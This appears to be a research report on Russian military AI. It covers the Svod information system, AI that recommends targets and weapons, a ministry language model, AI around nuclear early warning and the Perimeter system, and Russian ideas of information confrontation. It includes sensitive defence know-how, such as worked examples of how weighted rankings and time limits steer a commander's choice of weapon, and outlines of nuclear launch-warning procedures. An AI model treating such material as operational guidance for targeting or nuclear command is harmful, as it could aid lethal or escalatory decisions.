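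The database combines drone video, telemetry and data on the effects of strikes. It links each operator's footage to a personal number he receives in training, so instructors can see whether he is improving. Commanders use the database to study tactics, and developers use it to train AI. In September 2025 the ministry also convened a technical council to develop a unified system for managing drone missions.

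CSIS goes too far in saying that the personal numbers leave no room for falsifying results. A number identifies whose drone filmed a strike, but not whether the burning vehicle was a decoy or a wreck that somebody else had hit the week before. If a developer labels such footage as a successful strike, the neural network will learn to look for decoys and wrecks.

Belousov told war correspondents in June 2026 what this data is for. According to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), he called AI one of the ministry's priority projects and said that drones use it mostly for navigation and for recognising and locking on to targets. He added that neural networks have to be trained, and that the ministry was introducing a hardware and software complex called DC, filled with data for all drone units. DC may have grown out of the 2025 database, though neither RIA nor CSIS links the two. AI for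 air defence was among seven projects the ministry had to complete by the end of 2026.

Developers also have shared software called Platform-GNS, from a state aviation research centre. It lets engineers prepare data and train and test image-recognition networks without writing much code. Defence companies, ministry organisations and universities get it free under a special licence. One version is designed for recognising ground targets from the air and runs on Russian processors.

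### What Svod shares, and with whom

Svod is the ministry's attempt to connect the separate tools without rebuilding the whole army around them. Development began in 2024, and Belousov announced the system in August 2025. CSIS could not establish whether it was new or a reworking of older projects that had never matured. The "Center" grouping began testing it that autumn, and in December Belousov ordered its deployment in every grouping by September 2026.

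In a November 2026 interview, Shcherbinin told Sotak that the ministry had met the deadline because all six groupings were using Svod's services "to some extent" in September. By that standard, a grouping would count even if only a few of its headquarters had opened the map. Shcherbinin also said that more users, levels of command and services still had to be added.

He describes Svod as an "ecosystem" of digital services that exchange data and share common security. It carries information on the air situation, radio and radar activity, and engineering matters. Units use it to exchange target coordinates up and down the hierarchy and with neighbouring units. Direct exchange between neighbours matters because information in the Russian army has tended to go up to a senior headquarters and back down.

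Leonkov lists satellite images, aerial photographs, drone video and reconnaissance reports among Svod's sources. Combat vehicle crews receive tablets, which let a commander keep directing fire at a safe distance from the vehicle. Svod also stores data for training neural networks, so every unit that uses it may be helping to build future military AI. Leonkov admires the modular approach, in which Svod supplies the general picture and a separate system, Planshet-M-IR, runs the artillery batteries. His claim that the combination is making the army "a single network-centric organism" sounds much like earlier promises about the ESU TZ.

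Zvezda (2026), the Defence Ministry's television channel, reported Shcherbinin as saying that any soldier with an authorised device, not just an officer, can use Svod. Users can report faults by secure telephone, messaging app or chatbot, and the developer then corrects the program and sends everyone the update. Users can also propose new functions. This seems a much better way to collect feedback than sending a paper questionnaire round the headquarters, which helped to delay the ACCS.

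Shcherbinin denies that Svod is automated command because it supplies information and leaves people to decide how to use it. According to Zvezda, Svod's main task at present is to collect sensor data and display it conveniently, usually on a map. When a target appears, the commander decides which weapon to use against it.

The ministry has not kept to this distinction in its own publicity. In July 2026 Channel Five (2026), a Russian television channel, cited a ministry post about Belousov's visit to the "Center" grouping. According to the post, after ten months with Svod, officers there had built an "automated system" for striking the enemy. The grouping's commander added that everyone who used Svod had only praise for it.

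Both descriptions can be accurate, because Svod may only move information around while the units that use it connect it to programs that calculate fire and assign targets. The combination would work much like an automated command system, even though no single part would qualify as one. An agreement that covered only systems officially labeled "automated command systems" would therefore miss much of what happens at the front.

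Shcherbinin also says the best measure of Svod is how much it shortens the cycle from reconnaissance to strike. The theorists wanted the ACCS to shorten the same cycle, so the war has changed the means of doing this more than the aim. A commander who takes longer to check a target lengthens the cycle and so makes Svod look less effective.

### AI in combat trials

In a part of the same interview that Sotak summarised in a separate report, Shcherbinin described AI that does much more than share a map. The software combines data from technical sensors, open sources and satellites into a model of the situation that it keeps updating. AI identifies objects in the model and works out how they are connected. For instance, it might link a radio transmitter, three vans and a newly dug position, and suggest that they form a command post.

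The software then recommends targets and determines which objects need to be destroyed or suppressed. It can also recommend how best to use the available weapons, based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. Shcherbinin compared such systems to the products of the American companies Palantir and Anduril. He said that the ministry is introducing its own systems and that some are already in combat trials.

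The deputy minister did not name the systems or say how many units were involved. But he was describing on the record the job that Burenok had listed among AI's future uses five years earlier, and the ministry no longer treats it as a distant prospect.

Yuriy Cherevashenko, deputy commander of Ukraine's Air Force, told a parliamentary commission in October 2026 that Russia was using AI to recognise targets and plan strikes, at least to plot the routes of attacks. Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that he pointed to Russia's attacks on Odesa, which came in long series of waves with very short pauses. He thought this would be extremely difficult to organise without AI, but said the scale was hard to judge. He inferred the use of AI from the timing of the attacks, and conventional planning software with enough drones might produce the same pattern.

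### The language model and the experiments

The Defence Ministry has also begun to use AI for paperwork. More than 2,000 people in over 35 central command bodies have access to a reference system built on a large language model, according to *Kommersant*'s *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026) ("More than 2,000 people have gained access to the Defence Ministry's language model"). The ministry first tested the system on an open network, then moved it to a confidential one. The system searches laws and regulations through two commercial legal databases, summarises them and drafts short briefing notes. The ministry next plans to connect ministerial orders, guidance documents and field manuals, so that the model can look up the relevant passage before it answers.

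There is also a "multi-agent" document platform, in which several AI programs divide up a task. Zvezda reported that more than 1,400 people used it in a single day to build tables and condense long documents.

These systems make the low Russian ratings for military language processing seem out of date, at least for office work. They are not yet the thoughtful staff assistant that the theorists envision. The confidential network handles documents marked "for official use", a category below state secrets, while a plan for an offensive would normally be secret. A clerk can also check a summary of a regulation against the original, but a forecast of enemy intentions is much harder to check.

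It is unclear whose model the ministry is using. In its executive summary, CSIS writes that Russian developers are adapting foreign open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for military use, including Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA for language and YOLO for recognising objects in images. In the main text, CSIS is more tentative. It relies largely on job advertisements from civilian companies, where such models are common, and only predicts that the military will use the same models. The prediction is sensible, since no foreign supplier can switch off a downloaded model, but it doesn't show that a particular Russian headquarters uses Qwen.

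The ministry also wants to depend less on its traditional contractors. In *Kommersant*'s *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026) ("The Defence Ministry will take on IT development critical to the army"), Shcherbinin says the ministry used to hand all new software to the defence industry and now intends to develop the most necessary programs itself. This is part of a ten-year digital plan, with its main measures planned for the near future. In July he told the ministry's board that the whole effort was meant to achieve military superiority in present and future conflicts (*Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, 2026).

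Regulations have not kept pace, so the ministry can run a "military-technical experiment" with a technology that existing rules do not yet allow for general use. Shcherbinin told Sotak that during these experiments the ministry can restrict the number of users, give them a separate section of the network and impose other technical and organisational limits. Afterwards it assesses the risks and sets the requirements for wider use. He likened this to the special legal regimes under which Russia tests new technology in civilian life, and said that lawyers, engineers and the relevant services review every system.

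Experimenting with a tool before writing the rules for it is ordinary good practice when the tool summarises regulations. It would be more troubling for a tool that recommends targets, because the experiment would be on real people. Shcherbinin brought up this mechanism in answer to a question about safety and mentioned the language systems as examples. It is not clear from Sotak's report whether the combat trials run under the same arrangement.

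### Who takes the final decision?

Shcherbinin's clearest statement on this question is about Svod. Zvezda paraphrases him as saying that the commander himself decides how to strike a target, and quotes him directly as saying that the ministry's task is to give the commander information for that decision.

He may hold the same view of the AI that recommends targets and weapons, but the published summary of his remarks does not establish this. Sotak writes of "recommendations" on targets and weapons, which implies that somebody accepts or rejects them. But he also writes that such systems make it possible to determine which objects must be struck or suppressed, which leaves the human role unclear. The summary does not specify who approves a recommendation, how long that person has, or whether they can see the reasons for a ranking. It also does not mention any case in which the software may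 act without that person.

RIA Novosti caused confusion on the day the interview appeared by announcing combat trials of AI "for making decisions" in battle. That phrase is the agency's own. In the words it quotes, Shcherbinin says only that Russia is introducing such systems and that some are in trials. The Russian noun *reshenie* can mean either a decision or a technical solution. Shcherbinin used it in the second sense, to refer to products, so a hasty translation could give the false impression that Russia is testing automated "decisions" in combat.

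The ministry still seems to present the commander as the one who decides, but it has said much less about how the software shapes his options before he sees them.

### How a ranking can settle the choice

A small example with invented numbers shows how much that could be. Shcherbinin named the four criteria but did not explain how the software combines them, so the example assumes the simplest method, a weighted average.

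A drone finds a self-propelled howitzer behind the front. Three weapons can reach it, and the software scores each from 0 to 10. A higher score is always better, so a high score for cost means a cheap weapon.

| Weapon | Speed | Range | Accuracy | Cost | Time from order to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery barrage | 9 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 minutes |
| Loitering munition | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 9 minutes |
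| Guided missile | 8 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 minutes |

Someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. If speed counts for 50 percent, range and accuracy for 10 percent each, and cost for 30 percent, the barrage scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.7. The next table compares these weights with two other sets.

| Weights (speed / range / accuracy / cost) | Barrage | Loitering munition | Missile | Top recommendation |
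|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 6.25 | 6.5 | 6.75 | Missile |
| 20 / 10 / 30 / 40 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | Loitering munition |
| 50 / 10 / 10 / 30 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | Barrage |

The target and the weapons are the same in every row, but a different weapon ranks first under each set of weights. A programmer or staff officer may have chosen the weights months earlier, perhaps to save missiles during a shortage. A commander who sees only "1. Missile" would not know how the weights were chosen, or that one more point for the loitering munition's accuracy would have produced a tie in the first row.

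A time limit can change the recommendation. The software predicts that the howitzer will drive away six minutes after the drone spots it. Identifying the gun and ranking the weapons takes two minutes, which leaves four. The loitering munition needs nine minutes, so the software removes it from the list. Under the second set of weights, which favours cheap and accurate weapons, the software now ranks the barrage first, even though it is the least accurate of the three.

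The commander still has to approve the strike. He has one minute to approve the barrage if it is to land in time, and 30 seconds to approve the missile. If he spends 40 seconds watching the drone video, the missile is no longer an option either, and he can only approve the barrage or let the gun escape. Under one-man command, he will have to answer for either choice. The six minutes are also only a forecast. If the crew stays longer, there was enough time to use the loitering munition.

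The commander remains formally in the loop throughout, but the people who set the weights and the program that predicted the howitzer's departure have influenced the choice of weapon more than he has. The four criteria also leave out the danger to anyone living nearby, which a barrage would increase. Unless the software accounts for that danger somewhere else, the commander has to consider it himself within his one minute.

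## Where do Russian writers put AI in nuclear deterrence?

Russian officers and scholars mostly want AI to do the work that surrounds a nuclear decision, such as processing radar signals, maintaining missiles and guarding launchers. They want people to judge whether an attack is real and decide how to respond. But some also fear that American AI could find Russia's missiles or cut off its leaders. A country with that fear has a reason to retaliate faster and leave more of the process to machines.

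### Strategic deterrence and the 2024 doctrine

In Russian usage, strategic deterrence is the combined use of nuclear, conventional and non-military means to restrain an opponent in peace and war. The NATO Defense College divides the military means into nuclear and non-nuclear, with the latter including long-range conventional weapons such as the sea-launched Kalibr cruise missile. Even the ground forces claim a role, which General Salyukov and Colonel Shigin discussed in *Military Thought* in 2021. AI that helps a conventional missile find its target can therefore be part of strategic deterrence.

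Putin approved the current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The official English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), does not mention AI. It lists five conditions that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons, and three of them depend heavily on how Russia detects and interprets an attack:

- Russia receives "reliable data" on a launch of ballistic missiles against its own territory or its allies.
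- Russia receives reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial weapons, which then cross its border.
- An adversary's actions affect critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.

The other two conditions are an attack with weapons of mass destruction and a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version set a higher threshold for responding to a conventional attack, which had to threaten "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

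The doctrine does not define "reliable" or "massive", which matters most for the condition on air attack. Radar operators can use the first part of a ballistic missile's path to calculate where it will land, but cruise missiles and drones can turn, fly low and arrive mixed with decoys. Ukraine already sends large numbers of drones across the border, so somebody would have to decide which wave met the condition. That decision would require combining and sorting sensor data, the task for which Russian theorists consider AI most mature.

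The condition on infrastructure covers "actions" in general, so it might include a cyberattack on a command post as well as a bombing. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck early-warning radars near Armavir and Orsk, according to *The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead*, an interview with the American physicist Theodore Postol in the Slovak newspaper Štandard. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons; the conditions permit a nuclear response but do not require one.

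Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and command over them is centralised. Another principle is to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of a possible strike. Russia therefore has an official reason to be vague about its procedures, including any role software plays in them.

### From a detected launch to a launch order

The best public account of the warning chain comes from Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet procedure from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories:

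1. A satellite or radar detects a launch. Software assesses the signal and grades the threat, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. The command centre of the early-warning forces evaluates the alarm, and the air defence command may do so as well. Some alarms probably go up the chain automatically, with the evaluation to follow.
3. The General Staff's command centre validates the alarm. Its duty officer then sets up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz, probably with the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
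4. If they agree to act, they use terminals called Cheget, the "nuclear suitcases", to send a preliminary command. This opens the channels that could carry a launch order. In normal peacetime conditions, the system physically cannot execute one.
5. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
6. The leaders give the launch order or decide not to respond.

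The leaders can agree to the preliminary command fairly easily because it launches nothing. It also lets them postpone the harder decision until they have better evidence than a radar signal. Soviet planners considered launching on warning alone in the late 1960s but chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The designers of the command system had to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but only after the first explosions.

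It is uncertain whether Russia would still wait. Since 2020, its doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reported ballistic missile launches, and the 2024 version added air attacks. Podvig thinks this wording may be partly meant to make an attacker less sure of success. He expects the basic procedure to be much the same, because the main reasons for it have not changed.

Time is one of those reasons. *How Long It Would Take Russia to Respond to Potential Nuclear Attack* (Sputnik News, 2019) quotes Anatoly Nestechuk, a commander in the warning forces, as saying that the leadership would have "tens of minutes" to decide. That is plausible for a missile fired from the United States, but not for one fired from a submarine close to Russia. Podvig also notes that the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so its satellites could confirm an attack independently but could not give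 the leaders more time.

Russia may now be losing that confirmation. The blog of Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project recorded four working early-warning satellites in January 2024 and three in March 2025. According to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025), Podvig estimated in December 2025 that only one of the six Tundra satellites still worked, while the system needs at least four. A few days later he wrote in a follow-up that the satellites "may not be dead yet", so the number is uncertain.

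The radar network is in better shape than the satellites. In 2022 Sergey Suchkov, who headed the main missile-warning centre, described plans for new and upgraded radars through 2030, according to Army Recognition. The Voronezh-DM radars need fewer operators than older models. If the satellites are failing, Russia depends more on these radars and has fewer ways to check their warnings.

### What Perimeter does

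Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is a backup system for sending a launch order. Its command missiles transmit the order to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. This should allow some surviving missiles to launch even if an attack has destroyed the normal chain of command.

Podvig explains that the preliminary command authorises at least one reserve command post to give the launch order if the leaders no longer can. The post must first confirm nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Nobody outside the system knows how much discretion its operators have once these conditions are met.

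In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed something like the popular story in which a computer launches the missiles by itself. They considered switching on an automatic mode during a period of threat and telling the adversary about it, presumably to discourage a surprise attack on Moscow. Podvig finds in Soviet documents that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way. Postol, in the Štandard interview, considers automatic retaliation likely. Podvig has better evidence for the Soviet period, but it doesn't show how Russia has set up the system today.

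Perimeter still seems to exist. In the second half of 2026, Podvig published a post titled "Is the Dead Hand back? Well, it never went away". Samuel Bendett argues, in a passage that Fox News quoted, that its survival implies Russia prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automated ones. He may be right, but armed forces also keep old systems because replacing them is expensive and risky.

None of this requires AI. The reserve post's conditions are fixed rules, which Burenok would call automation. A learning system could become relevant if Russia wanted software to judge whether its leaders were dead or merely cut off by jamming.

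### The work AI would do around the weapons

*Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), which Oleg Shakirov compiled for the European Leadership Network, is the fullest survey of Russian writing on the subject. He found two groups of authors that only occasionally overlap. Military authors write about technical problems such as radar processing, mostly in military journals, while international relations scholars discuss AI's effect on strategic stability and arms control.

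Few of these proposals commit the Russian state to anything. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) compared the literature from the five official nuclear powers on AI in four nuclear functions and in surveillance. She found official sources on some of these uses for the United States, Britain, France and China, but only expert sources for Russia.

A reader's notes on Shakirov's study, posted on the website Knowt, give examples of what the Russian writers propose, though the notes are a weaker source than the study itself. In 2015, writers at the Peter the Great military academy suggested automating logistics for mobile missile units. They expected to process information 2.8 times faster but to make decisions only 1.3 times faster. Most of the gain would come from preparing decisions, as the cautious theorists of battlefield command expect.

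Other proposals are even further from the launch order. In 2018 researchers designed a neural network to predict how long components of missile systems would last, and first tried it on air-conditioning equipment. In 2021 Matvienko and Uvarov listed eight classes of task for AI in the Strategic Missile Forces, including finding the best route for communications, checking staff identities, guarding patrol routes with drones and supporting decisions in combat.

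Machines at nuclear sites may first be allowed to use force to guard the weapons. The notes describe a defence system called Dym-2 at launch sites for Yars and Avangard missiles. It can work by remote control or autonomously. Russian engineers are still trying to teach such systems to tell friends from intruders. A mistake could kill a soldier without affecting the missiles. A rule limited to launch decisions would not cover such systems.

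Some Russian writers propose using AI in early warning, which informs the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues that people cannot keep up with the volume of modern radar imagery and that neural networks should process it. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at IMEMO, has suggested that AI should assess an attack's scale, source and possible intentions, and develop scenarios for a response. Engineers cannot test a program's estimate of American intentions the way they can test whether it distinguishes a missile from radar noise.

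Saltini reports that Russian analysts especially favour AI for processing radar data, where they think malfunctions carry comparatively small risks. This seems too optimistic, because a radar error comes at the start of the warning chain and may affect every later decision. Some Russian experts worry about crisis stability even if AI has only a limited role. Stefanovich warns, in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, that machine analysis of a military situation could entirely replace human analysis.

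### Who confirms that a launch is real?

Suchkov gave the most concrete example of a human check. According to the Knowt notes, he said that when the warning system detected a North Korean missile launch in March 2022, the equipment worked automatically while his staff carried out the final analysis. Shakirov's study, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, quotes his statement that the radars and command posts establish that a launch has taken place, but personnel decide whether it is valid after studying the missile's parameters.

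Suchkov was describing a system he ran himself, but his account fits the older procedure that Podvig describes. It covers only one launch, though, and North Korea was unlikely to be attacking Russia. It doesn't show how long the staff took or what they would have done with several hundred warheads on the screen.

According to a summary of their views, the Russian military scholar Igor Fazletdinov and others hold that no level of AI should exclude people from the control loop of nuclear weapons. This leaves open whether people must be in the loop or only on it.

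Sergey Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, makes a similar distinction. He says the system for delivering combat orders is automated but not automatic, meaning it still needs people to act. He also rejects the idea that better AI will make human duty shifts unnecessary. Yury Anoshko, who heads a company that builds warning systems, would let AI do the mathematics and diagnose faults at radar stations. He wants people to make the decisions because a software error could have "irreversible consequences", and he mentions the film *Terminator* as a warning.

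The Don-2N radar near Moscow, part of the city's missile defences, illustrates the kind of control Russian writers have in mind. It can track more than 100 complex ballistic targets automatically, but operators still have to press a button to launch an interceptor. They can refuse to fire, but they have to base that decision on the computer's tracking because nobody could follow 100 warheads without it.

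In a 2025 Russian article on AI and human responsibility in general, Kovalev concludes that the human role "should not be nominal". In his view, an operator should be able to monitor the system, interpret its results and, if necessary, correct them. This would be a demanding standard for early warning, because an officer would need to understand why a neural network had classified a signal as a missile. An officer who did not understand the classification could still insist on a second source.

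### Fear for the missiles and the command posts

A state can wait for proof of an attack if enough of its weapons would survive one. Russia relies partly on mobile land-based launchers and submarines hidden at sea for this. Saltini describes how AI could search satellite images for signs of launch preparations and perhaps help track submarines with advanced sensors. A government that doubted its forces would survive might then plan to launch on warning.

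According to the Knowt notes, Russian experts worry about swarms of American cruise missiles that would use AI to fly extremely low and regroup on the way to nuclear targets. The European Leadership Network also reports concern about AI-enabled drones attacking nuclear forces or their command infrastructure. The 2024 doctrine also lists precision weapons, unmanned vehicles and anti-satellite systems among the main military risks.

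Losing command of the missiles would be as bad as losing the missiles themselves. An attacker could jam communications, destroy radars or use AI to find weaknesses in the software that connects them. Karasev (2020), another IMEMO researcher, notes that many experts want to treat AI and other information technologies as a factor in strategic stability, partly because nuclear command and communications are becoming digital. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that technical mistakes are more dangerous when the Russian and American militaries have no contact with each other.

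In a document that Podvig cites, Soviet planners assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If AI let an attacker find and destroy half of the survivors, and each remaining launcher could hit as many targets as before, Russia could still destroy about 40 targets with its mobile missiles alone.

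An attacker would therefore have to find nearly all of the launchers, and the submarines, at about the same time. Spotting a launcher in a morning satellite image would not be enough, because it could have moved by noon. But Russian planners may not count on this remaining so difficult, because they have to plan for American systems that might exist in ten or twenty years and whose software they cannot inspect.

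Russia can respond by building more launchers, hiding them better or adding new kinds of weapon, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle that Putin presented in 2018. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian critic of Poseidon, thinks it would fuel an arms race without adding much to deterrence. Russia could also launch earlier or automate more of the response, which would be cheaper but much more dangerous. According to Knowt's notes, Stefanovich thinks a fully automated retaliatory strike is technically feasible. He says people remain in control for now, but that delegating the decision to machines could be considered again if strategic stability deteriorated quickly.

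Vadim Kozyulin of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy gives earlier examples of such pressures in his lecture slides on military AI. The opening table, headed "technological predetermination", pairs railways, the telegraph and mobilisation plans with Germany's Schlieffen plan for a quick victory, and aviation with the idea of strategic bombing. AI could similarly reward whoever acts first. But the Soviet Union built a network of early-warning radars from the late 1960s and still decided not to depend on launching on warning, which suggests that leaders have some choice.

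AI might also make leaders too confident. According to the same notes, Protasov and other Defence Ministry researchers imagine two outcomes. AI could make deterrence universal and strategic stability absolute, or a state could wrongly believe it has assured superiority, raising the risk of unintended escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists ways researchers think AI could contribute to that risk, including machine miscalculation, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare.

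### Has Russia put AI into nuclear command?

CNA suggested in 2021 that Russia might bring AI into nuclear command and control. Later evidence supports this for the staff work and support systems around the weapons, but there is no comparable evidence for using AI in the decision to launch.

If AI is defined broadly, some of the technology was in place well before 2021. The Knowt notes report that the Strategic Missile Forces were using expert systems and decision support by 2009. Stefanovich writes that elements of AI already support management decisions about strategic nuclear forces. He adds that Russia and others use or plan to use such technology in logistics, maintenance and missile warning, and to make nuclear command more resilient.

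Bendett went further in a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judging that Russia was likely to apply AI in the command, control, management and use of its nuclear forces (CNAS 2024). This agrees with CNA's suggestion but does not confirm it independently, because Bendett also works for CNA.

The most suggestive evidence comes from Saltini's survey, which reports that Russian experts are interested in using AI to plan retaliation and potentially to transmit launch orders semi-automatically. Software that finds a working radio channel for an order the president has already given would leave the launch decision with him, provided it could not create or alter an order. Planning is more sensitive because a president with a few minutes to choose may see only the options that software has prepared.

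Saltini found very little public Russian discussion of command functions, and considered Russia less transparent than China about human control of nuclear weapons. The lack of evidence for AI in the launch decision is therefore only weak evidence that Russia has kept it out. Karakayev's statements and the doctrine's rule that the president decides are stronger evidence, but neither rules out software that heavily influences the decision.

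### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of quiet days. These numbers are invented to make the calculation easy.

Over 10 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. There would also be 9,999,900 quiet days, with about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, or about 1 percent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

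P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

The detector is still useful, since an attack is nearly 1,000 times more likely after the alarm than before it. But an attack was so unlikely to begin with that the alarm is still about 99 percent likely to be false. Anyone who took "99 percent of attacks detected" to mean "99 percent certain of an attack" would make a catastrophic mistake.

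The value of a human check depends on whether the person can tell real alarms from false ones. A hypothetical officer with separate evidence confirms 95 percent of the real alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. The table compares this officer with two others who have authority but no useful information.

| Check after the alarm | Real attacks confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
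|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Officer approves every alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Officer approves half at random | about 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Officer uses separate evidence | 94 | 500 | 16% |

The officer with separate evidence removes 95 percent of the false alarms, but a confirmed alarm is still much more likely to be false than real. He also wrongly rejects about five real attacks. Under the older Soviet procedure, the leaders could recover from that mistake because they would detect the explosions and could still retaliate. If they instead planned to launch on warning, they would have a reason to pressure the officer to approve more alarms, including false ones.

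In September 1983, a Soviet duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked a missile warning against separate evidence. Satellites had indicated several launches from the United States, and the computer had automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command. Petrov found no visual confirmation. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve more missiles, and that the new system was unreliable, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators later traced the error to software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

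Podvig thinks the usual claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. Other officers would probably have recognised the error, and the worst likely result was a preliminary command. He shifts some of the credit from Petrov to the procedure. The checks worked because several people could ask different questions before anyone had to do something irreversible.

In another incident, in January 1978, a radar commander in the Soviet Far East ran a computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer simulated a Chinese attack, which reached the General Staff as an alarm. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. Improving the radar would not have prevented this, because the equipment was processing the false data correctly.

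If a crisis raises the chance of an attack on a given day to one in 100, the same detector's alarm is about 91 percent likely to be real. An officer who knows about the crisis is right to take the alarm more seriously. But leaders who wrongly believe that war is imminent will give a false alarm the same credibility. In Saltini's tabletop exercises, leaders tended to accept the AI's advice when it agreed with what they already thought.

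Better AI could reduce the number of false alarms. To make a peacetime alarm in this example even 50 percent likely to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 quiet days. To be 95 percent confident that they had done so, they would need some 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm. They could save time by replaying old sensor data, but old data might not include the next strange reflection of sunlight. They would have to use simulations to test how well the system would detect a real nuclear attack.

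Human checks add nothing when the officer has only the computer's conclusion, when a second program uses the same faulty data, or when he has too little time to look or will be punished for disagreeing. Reliable equipment could also weaken these checks. Soviet operators were willing to doubt their equipment because they knew it often failed. An officer who had worked for ten years with a system that had never raised a false alarm would have much less reason to doubt the first one.

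## How does AI fit Russian ideas of information confrontation and hybrid war?

Russian military writers mostly see AI as a faster way to do two old jobs, disrupting an enemy's command and influencing what people believe. They expect opponents to use it against Russia in the same ways, and they expect both sides to start before a war begins. That gives Russia a reason to say little about how its own command software works.

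### Hybrid war as something the West does

Since 2014, people in the West have usually used "hybrid war" to mean Russia's mix of force, deniable agents, cyberattacks and propaganda. Russian writers mostly use the term for what they believe the United States and its allies do to Russia and its friends. Their examples include sanctions, media campaigns and "colour revolutions", popular uprisings that they think Western governments organise. According to Puranen and Kukkola, such ideas became so prominent before 2022 that Russian theorists were moving away from treating armed struggle as the defining element of war.

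Puranen and Kukkola cite Bashkirov, who argued in 2021 that AI could be used in hybrid warfare and have serious social, political and economic effects. A Russian author who writes this may well be describing a threat to Russia, though a Western reader could easily take it for a Russian plan.

### Gerasimov's 2013 article

The best-known case of this confusion began on 27 February 2013, when the *Military-Industrial Courier* published an article by Gerasimov. The phrase "hybrid war" does not appear in the key portions that the journalist Robert Coalson translated and HuffPost later ran.

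Gerasimov was writing largely about the Arab Spring. He argued that states no longer declared wars, and that political, economic and informational measures had in many cases become more effective than weapons. In his account, states used open force late in a conflict, often disguising it as peacekeeping. He admitted that Russian officers had only a "superficial understanding" of such methods and asked the Academy of Military Sciences to help develop a theory of them.

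Gerasimov's article contains only a few lines on AI. He thought that a fully robotised unit, able to fight independently, might soon appear, and he asked what sort of robots Russia needed. In a separate passage he wrote that the information space offered "wide asymmetrical possibilities" for weakening an enemy's forces. He did not connect the two subjects, though later theorists did.

Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, posted the translation on his blog under a title that included the words "Gerasimov Doctrine". In Berlin Policy Journal's *The Gerasimov Doctrine*, he calls this a mistake he will always regret. He had only wanted a catchy headline, and his text explained that the article was not a doctrine, but newspapers and some official Western documents adopted the phrase. Galeotti says Gerasimov was describing what he saw as a new Western way of war, and probably had not written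 the article himself.

Russia's seizure of Crimea a year later made the misreading tempting. Coalson was struck by how closely the article matched events in Ukraine, although he also recognised that it described how Moscow saw the West.

Galeotti's correction is right about the word "doctrine", but Gerasimov's article is more than a complaint. Gerasimov wanted Russia to improve its own activities in the information space, and he asked scientists for a theory of an enemy's methods, so he was probably interested in using them. The article is good evidence of that interest, but it provides little evidence of any particular plan.

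### The two sides of information confrontation

Russian theorists have their own term, information confrontation (*informatsionnoe protivoborstvo*), for the struggle over information systems and over what people believe, in peace as well as war. Its technical side concerns networks, sensors, communications and data, while its psychological side concerns the minds of commanders, soldiers and the public.

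An official definition of the narrower term "information war" includes both. Thomas (2019), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, quotes it from a Defence Ministry document of 2011. The ministry describes a conflict between states with four aims:

- damaging information systems and critical structures
- undermining political, economic and social systems
- running mass psychological campaigns against a population
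- forcing a state to take decisions that benefit its opponent

A cyberattack on a power company could serve all four. The blackout is a technical effect, but people left without power for two days may also lose confidence in their government. *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations* traces this breadth to the Russian understanding of information as both technical data and the content of people's thinking. Decision-support software involves both, because it takes in data and produces output that a commander treats as a judgement.

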